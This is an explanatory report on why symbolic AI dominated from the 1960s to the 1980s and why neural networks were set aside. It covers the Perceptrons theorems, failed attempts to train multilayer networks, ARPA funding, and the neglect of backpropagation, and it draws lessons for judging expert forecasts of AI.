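# What the long dominance of symbolic AI reveals about expert consensus in forecasting AI

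## What were symbolic AI and its rivals, and how can a past consensus be measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a named field of research in the mid-1950s. Its founders had different ideas about how to build an intelligent machine, but from the late 1960s to the late 1980s most leading researchers backed what is now called symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates explicit symbols by rules. The main alternative was the neural network, a system of simple connected units that learns from examples. Most of these researchers considered it a failed idea, but neural networks now underlie almost all leading AI systems.

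The episode bears on how far to trust experts when they forecast AI. The leaders of the field seem to have shared a wrong view of method for about twenty years. Hardly anyone asked them their views at the time, however, so the consensus itself requires some reconstruction.

### Symbols, networks and statistics

A symbolic program stores statements about the world and derives new ones from them by rules. Donald Michie ran the most important British AI laboratory of the period, at Edinburgh, and Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, described a case small enough to follow by hand. A blind robot lives in a world with only two places, "here" and "there". One of the rules in its program, slightly simplified, is:

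held(thing) and at(robot, place) implies at(thing, place)

In English, this means that if the robot holds a thing, the thing is wherever the robot is. Given two more facts, that the robot holds a red block and that the robot is "there", the program can conclude that the red block is "there", although nobody told it so.

Planning works the same way. To move something red from "here" to "there", the program searches for a proof that some chain of actions ends with a red thing "there". The actions in that proof are the plan: let go, go here, pick up, go there. But the program also needs statements about everything an action leaves unchanged, for instance that letting go of a thing does not change where it is. Michie reported that these statements become so numerous that automatic deduction is intractable, even in this toy world.

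A neural network contains no such sentences. Its basic unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. With two inputs:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

Connectionism is the research tradition of seeking intelligence in networks of simple units, each of which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Suppose one unit detects whether a robot hand is holding something. The hand's pressure sensor reads 0.8 and its light sensor reads 0.5, with weights of 2 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5. The sum is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.1, which is above the threshold, so the unit outputs 1, meaning "holding something". If that answer is wrong, a training procedure lowers the weights a little and tries the next example. After enough examples the weights may sort the cases correctly, but a person could not read a rule off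 any single weight.

The best-known early network was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes the hardware version as a 400-pixel camera feeding a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs. A single adjustable layer limits the patterns that a network can recognise. Extra layers remove the limit but make training harder, because an error at the output could come from any weight in any layer. Backpropagation later made such training practical by passing the error backwards through the layers to adjust every weight.

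Statistical methods form a third tradition, which histories that describe a contest between two traditions tend to overlook. These methods estimate probabilities from data, with or without a neural network. Haigh illustrates how they differ from symbolic AI with two sentences that linguists credit to Anthony Oettinger, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". A symbolic program has to include the fact that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. A statistical program needs no facts about insects, because it can count how often one word follows another. If "fruit" occurs 1,000 times in a body of text and "flies" comes next 20 times, the estimated probability of "flies" after "fruit" is 0.02.

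Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM used this approach in the 1970s. Its richest source of text was 100 million words of legal documents, which IBM had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a different approach, Bayesian networks, in which human experts specify which variables depend on which and the program updates its degrees of belief as data arrive. Jelinek's models lacked the inspectable structure of Pearl's networks, and in that respect were closer to neural networks. According to Communications of the ACM, IBM did not consider Jelinek's work to be AI, which matters for the head count later in this report.

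### A short timeline

- 1955–56: McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, ask for money for a summer workshop, which meets at Dartmouth College in 1956. They conjecture that any feature of intelligence can "be so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". "Neuron nets" is one of their seven topics, and Marvin Minsky has already built a machine that simulates learning in nerve nets.
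- Late 1950s: Rosenblatt builds the perceptron with US Navy money.
- 1969 to the early 1980s: Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, on what a single layer cannot do. Symbolic AI becomes the mainstream.
- 1980s: Companies rush to buy expert systems, symbolic programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists to a narrow task. The showpiece is XCON, which starts with 480 rules for configuring computer orders.
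- 1986: David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publish their paper on backpropagation in *Nature*.
- Late 1980s to the 2000s: The expert-system market collapses and the AI winter sets in, a long slump in funding and interest. Attendance at AI conferences falls from its 1986 peak to a low around 1999. Statistical methods meanwhile take over language processing, by about 1992.
- 2012: A neural network, AlexNet, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*.
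- Present: Trained neural networks power most of what companies sell as AI.

The entries deliberately omit the first AI winter that IEEE Spectrum, like many popular accounts, places in the 1970s. Haigh disputes that it happened in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. The AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the computer scientists' professional society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, which seems inconsistent with a winter. Both accounts may be partly right, since money could tighten at a few famous laboratories while the field as a whole grew. The disagreement is mostly about which kind of record to use, and the same problem affects any attempt to establish what researchers believed.

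### Reading belief from traces

Textbooks probably come closest to recording what a field treats as settled, because a teacher has to decide what to leave out. The major AI textbooks of the early 1980s left out neural networks almost entirely. This omission is good evidence of what their few authors, from a handful of universities, considered settled, but weaker evidence of what everyone else did. It is better evidence of what the next generation learned. In 1994 the professor leading Manchester University's AI group named neural networks as the "most recent" of the field's successes, although they were as old as the field.

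Official curricula lag behind enthusiasm for a field. In 1968 the ACM's model curriculum offered AI as one advanced elective among 22 courses. The society did not make AI and robotics a subject for every student until 1991, when it gave them nine lecture hours, as Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* recounts. The boom was over by then, so a historian who dated enthusiasm for AI by the curriculum would place its peak in the middle of the slump.

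Prizes also lag behind expert opinion, and they are awarded by the wider computer science profession, not just AI researchers. Four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, were symbolic AI researchers. The citation reprinted in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* credits Allen Newell and Herbert Simon with helping to develop the concept of the computer as a manipulator of "symbolic structures" as well as numbers. They won in 1975, and no one won for AI again for 19 years. That gap more likely reflects the rise of theoretical computer science, which had nine laureates in the meantime, than a decline in symbolic AI, which dominated AI research in those years. Three pioneers of neural networks shared the 2018 award, six years after AlexNet had shown how well their approach could work.

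Funding is the evidence of past consensus that is easiest to misread. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, reportedly outspent the rest of the world on AI in the 1960s, mostly at MIT and Stanford, without formal competitive review. Its grants therefore show what a few officials thought of a few laboratories. Cuts are just as hard to interpret. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding work with no direct military use because of worries about the Pentagon's hold on universities, not because of the merits of symbolic AI or neural networks. Researchers' beliefs about AI could also differ from what funding levels suggested. The same year, John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote a memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), to give a view of the field "independent of the problem of support". It opens by claiming that machines will ultimately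 manage any intellectual task that humans can.

Conference programmes show who had standing in the field. At the main international AI conference of 1977, Simon, Minsky, McCarthy and researchers from Simon's line of students gave six of the nine invited papers. But programmes are a poor guide to dissent, because reviewers filter it out and dissenters leave. Brachman (1990), in *The Future of Knowledge Representation*, complained that programme committees had discouraged experimental work even within symbolic AI. Neural-network researchers had their own conference from 1987. When the organisers of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists onto their committee in 2011, few were interested.

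The remaining option is polls. Michie reported one from 1972, of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear who ran the poll, and Michie's article has almost nothing on how the 67 came to take part. The poll is still valuable because, according to Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, the next known survey on human-level AI came three decades later. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, used a Delphi study, a structured way of collecting expert judgements, to get dates for prototypes and commercial products. Both polls were about timing, and none of the questions that Michie reports was about which approach would succeed. The closest was about how soon brain studies would contribute to machine intelligence.

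A third poll did cover foundations. In *How Is a Knowledge Representation System Like a Piano?*, Smith (1978) sent a very long questionnaire to researchers in knowledge representation, the part of symbolic AI concerned with how to write knowledge down for a program. Brachman and Smith, in *Special issue on knowledge representation*, wrote that the replies showed "an astounding range and variety of opinions". Researchers within the symbolic camp disagreed about logic, procedures and even what a representation was.

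But the questionnaire went only to people already working in symbolic AI. Its checklist of 66 research issues includes frames, quotation and inheritance, but not learned connection weights. Smith partly saw the problem and warned respondents that "the questions betray us". The respondents shared the premise that made the questions sensible. Twelve years later, Brachman wrote that AI had assumed from its earliest days, often without saying so, that people can write down whatever a machine must know about the world. Polls rarely detect such an assumption because nobody thinks to ask about it.

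Together, the traces are good evidence that the people who ran the leading American laboratories and wrote the textbooks worked within symbolic AI and saw little future in neural networks. They are weaker evidence that experts on machine intelligence in general thought so. Many people who worked on pattern recognition were in engineering schools and did not call their subject AI, and Jelinek's group was at a company. If "AI researcher" comes to mean someone who works with symbols, agreement among AI researchers about symbols follows from the definition.

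The traces also provide very little evidence of how confident experts were. An author who gave neural networks a one percent chance of succeeding and an author who gave them thirty percent might both have left them out of a textbook. That difference matters a lot when judging forecasters, but it mostly can't be recovered.

### Three kinds of forecast

Much of the argument about whether early AI experts were good forecasters mixes up three kinds of prediction. A timing forecast gives a date for some ability. Simon made a famous one in 1960, when he predicted that machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". A method forecast names the approach that will produce the ability. A forecast of the field's fortunes concerns money, jobs and reputation. In 1984, during the expert-system boom, Drew McDermott of Yale warned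 a conference panel that inflated expectations "will eventually result in disaster", and described a worst case in which the funding vanished within five years. He called this scenario unlikely, but much of it came true.

Skill at one kind of forecast need not carry over to another, as Michie's 1973 article shows. Respondents to its poll were cautious about timing, splitting roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 for human-level intelligence. Michie was certain about method, writing that recent work had "left no doubt" that only knowledge-based systems could solve machine translation. By the late 1980s, Jelinek's group was translating by statistics, with striking results. A defender could answer that today's translation systems do contain a great deal of knowledge, but that it is learned instead of written in. That supports the idea that translation needs knowledge, but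 not the research programme Michie drew from it.

McDermott's warning could hold even if symbolic AI was the right method, because funding for a sound approach can collapse if its promoters promise too much too soon.

Timing and method are not fully independent, however, because people often work out a date from the method they have in mind. In the 1980s Doug Lenat started Cyc, a project to give a program common sense by writing down everyday knowledge. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program would know enough to learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has 30 million rules, according to Communications of the ACM, but it never reached the reading stage. Lenat had estimated how long it would take to write the rules, and his estimate could serve as a forecast of machine common sense only if writing rules was the way to achieve it.

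## Was there good reason to give up on neural networks in the 1960s?

The forecast about AI methods that did most to shape the next twenty years was that neural networks would not lead to intelligent machines. Popular histories often trace this forecast to one book, *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969), which worked out mathematically which patterns a perceptron can and cannot recognise. Its theorems are correct, but AI researchers drew a much broader conclusion from them than they support.

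### What the theorems cover

The perceptron that Minsky and Papert analysed classifies a picture on a grid in two stages. First, many small units each compute something simple about the picture, such as whether three particular points are all black. Then a single threshold unit combines their results in a weighted sum. Training adjusts the weights but doesn't change the small units.

The theory needs some limit on the small units, because a unit that could take in the entire picture could do the whole job alone, leaving nothing to prove. Minsky and Papert mostly limited how many points a unit may take in, and called the largest such number the order of the perceptron.

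Some tasks need only a low-order perceptron. A figure is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, if no white point lies on the line between any two of its black points. A perceptron can therefore test for convexity with units that each take three points as input. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, recalled that more than half of the book was about what perceptrons can do, and that a small one can easily tell triangles from squares.

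The simplest task that defeats a single threshold unit is exclusive-or. The unit has two inputs, and it should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Using the rule that the unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ θ, each of the four cases puts a condition on the weights:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output wanted | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

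Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be larger than θ, but the bottom row requires it to be smaller. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no amount of training can find them.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit has weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. It connects to the output with a weight of −2, while the inputs also connect directly to the output with weights of 1. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, so it switches on when one input is on and it receives 1, but stays off when both are on and it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

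This was already known in 1969. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the surviving participants two decades later. His *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) cites a 1961 review in which J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to show the limits of a single layer. Hawkins called extra layers the most attractive remedy, but noted that nobody had a general way to train them.

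Minsky and Papert added an account of how the difficulty grows with the size of the picture. One of their examples is parity, or whether the number of black points is odd or even, which for two points is the same as exclusive-or. They proved that for a picture with n points, at least one of the small units has to take input from all n.

Suppose a perceptron of order k computes parity on n points. Parity depends only on how many points are black, not on which ones, so averaging the weights over every rearrangement of the points gives a perceptron that still computes parity. Its weighted sum depends only on the number of black points, m, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k, because no unit takes in more than k points. This polynomial must be below the threshold when m is 0, at or above it when m is 1, below it again when m is 2, and so on up to n. A polynomial that crosses the same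 level n times has a degree of at least n, so k cannot be smaller than n.

In the Mark I, Rosenblatt's hardware perceptron, each unit took input from at most 40 of the 400 pixels. To compute parity on that grid, the machine would have needed at least one unit connected to all 400.

The other main example is connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert showed that the required order again grows without limit, and that a grid of 100 by 100 points already requires units that take in many hundreds of points. Their proof for perceptrons whose units each cover only a small patch of the picture needs almost no mathematics.

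Suppose a long figure has two possible versions of each end and is originally in separate pieces. Redrawing either end alone joins the pieces, but redrawing both leaves the figure in pieces again. If the weighted sum for the original figure falls short of the threshold by 1, redrawing either end alone must add at least 1. The figure is so long that no unit covers both ends, so redrawing both adds the two amounts together. The sum ends up above the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the exclusive-or problem again, with the two ends of the figure as the two inputs.

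An ordinary program can easily check whether a figure is connected. It can pick a black point, mark every black point it can reach through neighbouring black points, erase the marked ones and check whether any remain. Minsky and Papert wrote that they were surprised at how little memory a serial computer needs for the task. The contrast helped their case a lot, because it showed that networks were weak at a task that the computers used for symbolic AI did well.

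Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review of *Perceptrons* that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. The book's cover shows two patterns, one connected and one not, and Block thought it virtually impossible to tell by eye which was which. His reply is fair on parity, at least for someone who wants to model human perception, but less convincing on connectedness, because people easily see where one object stops and another begins in an everyday scene. Rosenblatt himself considered this one of the hardest problems perceptrons faced.

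All these results concern machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert wrote only a paragraph about networks with several layers, and proved no theorem about them. The virtue they most admired in the perceptron was that, as Rosenblatt had shown, training will find weights that do the job after a finite number of corrections, if such weights exist. They saw no reason to suppose that such virtues would carry over to more layers, and recorded "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" in a passage quoted by Olazaran. But they also called it an important research problem to confirm or reject this judgement, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful learning theorem for several layers.

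So the book does not prove the claim that mattered most for the future of neural networks. Block made much the same complaint. Rosenblatt's camp regarded the single layer as "a temporary handhold", but Block thought Minsky and Papert had treated it as the finished design.

### How the work was going

The judgement against neural networks was unproved, but it could still have been reasonable, because researchers in the 1960s had practical evidence as well as theorems. Three American groups had built learning machines, and all three were in difficulty by the middle of the decade.

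The public first saw Rosenblatt's perceptron in 1958, as a simulation on an IBM computer. It learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right side of a picture, and got 97 out of 100 trials right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt later complained that the popular press had covered the story like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

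The demonstration was much narrower than it sounded. The machine grouped pictures by how far they overlapped on the grid, not by shape. According to Olazaran, it would have failed to tell triangles from squares if they had turned up at random on either side. (Papert's remark about triangles and squares does not conflict with this, because Minsky and Papert could choose suitable small units, while Rosenblatt wired them at random.)

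Rosenblatt knew about the problem. His 1962 book lists fifteen open questions, including how to train the earlier connections in a network with more layers. He called two of them, separating a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations, "the most baffling impediments" to progress towards abstract thought. His list overlapped a good deal with the one Minsky and Papert published seven years later.

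At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow's group built the Madaline, whose largest hardware version had 1,000 adjustable weights. A fixed circuit took the majority of several units' binary outputs. If the majority was wrong, the training rule adjusted the unit in that majority whose sum was nearest the threshold, since that unit needed the smallest change to flip its output. The rule worked because its designers knew how the fixed circuit combined the outputs.

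Once the second layer was also adjustable, that knowledge was no longer available. Widrow's group had a procedure that worked in small experiments, such as one with three units in the first layer and one in the second, but it came with no guarantee and they could not generalize it. "We tried to adapt layered neural nets, and never succeeded," Widrow told Olazaran. Meanwhile, their learning rule for a single unit was working very well in other applications, first in antennas that tune out jamming and later in telephone modems. By about 1966 the group had basically stopped working on neural networks.

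Minos was the largest of the three machines, with 6,600 adjustable weights. A team at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built it with Army money from 1960 on. In one early test, the team trained it on 75 slides showing 15 kinds of military map symbol. After 75 passes, it still got about five wrong per pass on the same slides it had trained on. The test ended when the projector broke down. Olazaran found the published reports too patchy to judge how good Minos was, but nothing in them looks like a breakthrough.

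The SRI team also failed to train a second layer. Charles Rosen, who had started the project, said that "everybody was aware of that problem". As the Army's money ran out, the team switched to Shakey, a mobile robot that used symbolic planning. They also hired one of Minsky's former students, who taught them the programming language LISP.

All three groups met the same obstacle because their units jumped from off to on at a threshold. Suppose the hidden unit in the exclusive-or network has a threshold of 1.5 and starts with weights of 0.6 and 0.6. With both inputs on, its sum is 1.2, so it is off when it should be on. Raising one weight to 0.7 makes the sum 1.3, but the unit is still off and the error at the output is unchanged. A procedure that tries small adjustments and keeps the helpful ones therefore cannot detect that this one was in the right direction.

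Removing the thresholds makes the extra layer useless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The solution is a unit whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. Every small change in a weight then makes a small change in the output, so calculus gives the direction in which to move each weight in every layer, which makes backpropagation possible. Widrow, who was using calculus to train single layers, said that he "couldn't imagine" any way of doing it for several, though the idea looks minor in hindsight.

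### Did the evidence settle the matter, or did institutions?

Olazaran thinks the technical record does not explain why neural networks lost. He starts from a principle in the sociology of science that any result can be interpreted in more than one way, and that a dispute ends when one side can no longer sustain its interpretation. Minsky and Papert treated the parity theorem as damning, but Block could treat it as harmless. Neither side had proof for its view of networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert's intuition was that work on them would be sterile, while Block's was that their capabilities were "still mostly unexplored".

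On this account, symbolic AI prevailed because it had momentum, most of the computers and ARPA's backing, while Rosenblatt was short of money and increasingly alone. Olazaran returned to the dispute in a journal article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), which argues that the official reading of the debate, in which researchers had no choice but to abandon neural networks, was itself a product of symbolic AI's rise as an institution with its own funding system and lines of authority.

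Some of the best evidence for this comes from the winning side. Papert admitted to "some hostility in the energy behind the research", and said that part of the drive came from seeing money and effort go into what he considered misleading applications of networks. *Perceptrons* dismisses most earlier writing on the subject as "without scientific value". In 1976 Newell and Simon counted the "absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for their view that intelligence consists of processing symbols. But a rival hypothesis had existed a few years earlier, and its absence was partly the result of the dispute, so it was weak evidence about who had been right.

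The dates, however, count against the view that *Perceptrons* killed the field. Widrow's group and the SRI team had both left neural networks by about 1966, three years before the book came out. Marvin Denicoff, who handled research funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book appeared. Of the three groups, only Rosenblatt's was still working on perceptrons in 1969, and he died in a boating accident two years later. Olazaran reports all this and describes the book as a final push in a crisis that was already well under way.

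The people who left also gave a technical reason. Nils Nilsson of the SRI team told Wenz (2017), in *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, that networks fell out of favour mainly because "no one then could figure out a way to train multi-layer neural nets". Nilsson may have been inclined to see the switch as reasonable, since he went on to a distinguished career in symbolic AI. But Widrow gave the same reason, and he had little stake in defending symbolic AI because he left for signal processing and returned to neural networks in the 1980s.

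These recollections date from more than twenty years after the event, and Minsky's influence predated the book. He had argued with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, published much of his criticism in 1961, and consulted for SRI while Minos was running. Rosen remembered that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". It is hard to say how much of the discouragement at SRI came from Minos itself and how much from Minsky's criticism.

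Olazaran's principle cannot settle this either, because it rules out one of the answers in advance. He holds that the winning side's technical superiority can never explain why a dispute ended, since superiority is what the dispute is about. If so, no historical evidence could show that researchers abandoned neural networks because the alternative was technically better. His interviews are more informative than his theory. They mostly support the view that researchers left because they were stuck and had better things to work on, and that institutions explain more about why so few of them, or their students, came back.

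### Were the computers too weak?

A common defence of the consensus is that it was right for its time. On this view, giving up on neural networks in the 1960s did little harm because they need enormous computing power, which nobody had then. Patrick Winston, who long directed MIT's AI laboratory, told Wenz that "there were no impressive results until computers grew up", which he thought happened only in the decade before 2017.

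The defence is correct if the standard is AlexNet, which had about 60 million weights, more than 100,000 times as many as the Mark I perceptron's 512. No research budget of the 1960s could have closed that gap.

But neural networks did useful things before AlexNet. The networks that made connectionism respectable around 1990, including ones that read handwritten digits and played backgammon, had roughly ten to twenty thousand weights, only two or three times as many as Minos had in the early 1960s.

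Their computing needs can be estimated roughly. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each example. With 20,000 weights, 10,000 examples and 20 passes through them, the total is:

6 × 20,000 × 10,000 × 20 = 2.4 × 10¹⁰ operations

The fastest computers of the mid-1960s could do very roughly a million such operations per second, so this would have taken them about seven hours. Digit readers reuse each weight at many places in the image, which multiplies the work several times, so a day or two is more realistic. The backgammon player needed roughly 2 × 10¹³ operations, which would have taken nearly eight months.

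A day or two on one of the fastest computers in the world was a lot to ask for an unproven idea, especially since researchers usually have to train a network many times before they get it right. The neural network groups also had worse access to computers. The SRI team did not have its own digital computer until June 1964, more than four years into the Minos project, which is one reason it built special hardware. The big machines available for AI were mostly at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, where symbolic researchers had priority.

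Data was as much of an obstacle as speed. The SRI team had to mount each map symbol on its own photographic slide, and ended up with 75. According to Communications of the ACM, the US Postal Service supplied the training data when Bell Labs took up digit recognition in the mid-1980s. Even then, the technology did not go into commercial cheque-reading machines until 1996. It is therefore unlikely that anyone could have sold a useful neural network of several layers in 1970.

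Showing that such a network could learn at all was a much smaller task, and the one relevant to the "sterile" judgement. Papert describes a 1980s network that learned exclusive-or in 2,232 training steps. At a generous thousand operations per step, that is about two million operations, which a top machine of the mid-1960s could do in a couple of seconds. Papert says more generally that the influential new demonstrations ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease".

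Papert made this remark to show that the connectionist revival owed more to cultural fashion than to technical progress, and he still expected networks to cope badly with problems of realistic size. But the remark undermines the hardware defence of his own book. If the demonstrations were easy in 1970, researchers had the hardware to test the book's judgement about networks with several layers almost as soon as it appeared, but they lacked the training method.

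### The training method that few followed up

Researchers did not entirely lack a way to train multilayer networks. The mathematics behind backpropagation had been in use for years in optimal control, the branch of engineering that works out, for example, the best sequence of steering commands for a rocket. A control engineer can start from how far the rocket misses its target and work backwards through the flight, calculating how much each command contributed to the miss. The calculation is nearly the same for a neural network, with layers in place of the moments of the flight and weights in place of the commands.

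Olazaran quotes Yann LeCun, one of the researchers behind the Bell Labs digit readers, as saying that back-propagation resembles the control theorist Lev Pontryagin's work closely enough to credit him with discovering it in the late 1950s. Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho published a mathematically similar procedure in 1969, the same year as *Perceptrons*. Such similarities are much easier to see afterwards, and Olazaran warns against reading too much into them, since none of these engineers were trying to train neural networks.

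As a doctoral student at Harvard in the early 1970s, Paul Werbos developed a way of passing derivatives backwards through a system and wanted to use it to train networks of several layers. His thesis committee was doubtful and told him to talk to someone with a reputation in the field, so in 1970 or 1971 he went to see Minsky. By Werbos's account, he explained that real neurons respond by degrees rather than simply switching on and off, so calculus applies to them, which offered a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*. Minsky told him that the work was not promising.

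Werbos is not a neutral witness, but Minsky remembered the episode too. When Olazaran asked him about funding in the 1960s, Minsky mentioned that backpropagation might be an old idea and tried to recall who had brought it to him. Olazaran suggested Werbos, and Minsky agreed at once. He called the idea "certainly trivial" and said he had not considered it practical. He granted that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. He also objected that the method learns very slowly and that such methods tend to get stuck at a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, even though much better settings exist.

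These were sensible worries. Symbolic researchers had tried many programs that improved themselves by small steps, and these had often stalled. But nobody knew how serious the problem would be for networks of several layers, because hardly anyone had trained one. It turned out to be far less damaging than Minsky expected.

Werbos then wrote a simpler paper on training a multilayer perceptron. He recalls a Harvard scientist telling him that it was clear and would work but was not enough for a doctorate. His 1974 thesis instead applied the method to forecasting political data and mentioned neural networks only in passing. In 1981 he proposed a neural network project to an MIT mathematician, who turned him down. David Parker in the United States and LeCun in France each arrived at similar methods in 1985, a year before the paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams that made backpropagation famous.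 Rumelhart told Olazaran that he had never heard of Werbos until well after that work came out.

If Minsky had encouraged Werbos and given him some computer time, a small network that learned exclusive-or could probably have existed by about 1972. That would have refuted the strongest reading of *Perceptrons* and might have drawn in students who went into expert systems instead. Digit readers might have followed as computers got cheaper, perhaps some years earlier than they did. AlexNet probably could not have arrived decades sooner, because it depended on graphics chips and on millions of labelled photographs from the internet. So in the delay of about fifteen years, researchers mostly lost time to learn how to build and train networks. How much that mattered depends on how much of that knowledge would have carried over to the larger networks that came later.

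At least three groups found the method within about two years in the mid-1980s, which suggests that cheap computers had made the idea easier to find and test. But cheap computers cannot be the whole explanation, since Werbos had the idea without them and spent a decade failing to interest anyone.

### "Not workable now" and "wrong in principle"

A researcher who gave up on neural networks in 1966 could have believed either that nobody could make them work with the methods and machines of the day, or that they were the wrong kind of mechanism for intelligence, whatever the methods and machines. Both beliefs were reasons to work on something else next, but only the first left a reason to look at neural networks again once methods and machines improved.

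Several of those who had built the machines held the milder view that neural networks would have to wait. Nilsson told Olazaran that when his team dropped neural networks, he still thought they "would have some use at some future time". Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, said that a large perceptron would have been pointless then, before modern chips. Even *Perceptrons* formally leaves the question open, although its word "sterile" suggests more than a delay.

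The evidence at the time supported that milder view quite well. Three capable groups had failed to train a second layer, data was scarce, and symbolic programs were producing more interesting results. The theorems were almost the only evidence for the stronger view, and they did not apply to networks with several layers of adjustable weights.

The field nevertheless concluded that neural networks were wrong in principle. Papert wrote that it was almost inevitable for AI to take *Perceptrons* "as proof that neural nets were universally bad", because AI researchers were looking for universal mechanisms and judged each candidate as a whole. He blamed this habit on a scientific culture that he and Minsky had helped to create. Someone who believed that neural networks needed a better training method would have had reason to listen when a student, Werbos, brought one, but Minsky thought he already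 knew that neural networks would fail.

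## What kept the symbolic approach dominant until the late 1980s?

By 1970 symbolic AI had no serious rival at the leading American laboratories. It kept its lead for almost twenty more years, even though computers got much cheaper and Werbos was offering a way to train networks with several layers. This was partly because a small group of people controlled most of the money and teaching, and in effect decided what counted as AI. Symbolic programs also had real successes, and researchers could usually explain their failures without doubting the method.

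### Money from one office

ARPA opened its office for computing research in 1962, with J. C. R. Licklider, who had taught at MIT, as its first director. After "showering MIT with government money", as Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM, he went back there to run Project MAC, a computing project that included Minsky's AI group. He later returned to ARPA for a second term. According to the National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. That is roughly $770,000 a year for AI at one university. Denicoff told Olazaran that the Office of Naval Research, which paid for Rosenblatt's work, typically had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer.

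AI researchers in the United States had few sources of funding besides ARPA, which supplied about three quarters of American AI funding in the decade from 1964, by an estimate that Olazaran cites. IBM had supported some of the earliest AI research, but an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against backing the field broadly.

ARPA held no formal competitions for funding, so applicants had to persuade one office whose staff already knew the main laboratories. But competitive review might not have helped neural networks much, because many of the reviewers would have come from those same laboratories. A second large funder with different advisers would probably have helped more.

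ARPA did pay for at least one rival method. From 1971 it spent $3 million a year on programs to understand speech, and two of the researchers it supported at Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker, relied purely on statistics. The National Academies report that the Bakers' approach soon began to outperform competing ones. But nobody had fully worked out in advance how to test the finished programs, and the results led to a dispute over whether the project had met its goals. ARPA ended it without the planned second phase. By then the Bakers had left for IBM. An agreed test might have shown other AI researchers much earlier how well statistical methods compared with programs that used hand-written knowledge of language.

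Funding grew much larger in the 1980s, for reasons that had little to do with evidence about methods. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, describes how Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading promoter of expert systems, spoke at the launch of a Japanese government AI project in Tokyo in 1981. He praised the project and called for more international collaboration, but back in the United States he toured computer science departments at his own expense to warn that the project threatened American industry.

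In 1983 ARPA announced Strategic Computing, a ten-year, $1 billion programme, and total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that Strategic Computing assumed the existing approaches to expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. The government was therefore funding the expansion of existing methods.

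### Who taught the field

The four symbolic researchers who won early Turing Awards were central to building the computer science departments at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, which are still the top three in the United States. Their students then taught elsewhere. Simon taught Feigenbaum, who taught Lenat, and another of Simon's students led the AI group at Manchester.

Textbooks spread the same views to people who had never met the researchers who held them. Haigh counts seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977. All eight authors held degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had written doctorates under Minsky. The seven did include one book on pattern recognition, the subject closest to Rosenblatt's, by Richard Duda and Peter Hart. But the most widely adopted, Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook, never mentioned connectionism, although Winston specialised in learning and vision.

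Elaine Rich, a recent graduate of Carnegie Mellon, wrote one of the main AI textbooks of the time (1983). She gave two sentences to learning programs that start from a random network, writing that "none of them have met with any degree of success" and that she would therefore not discuss them further.

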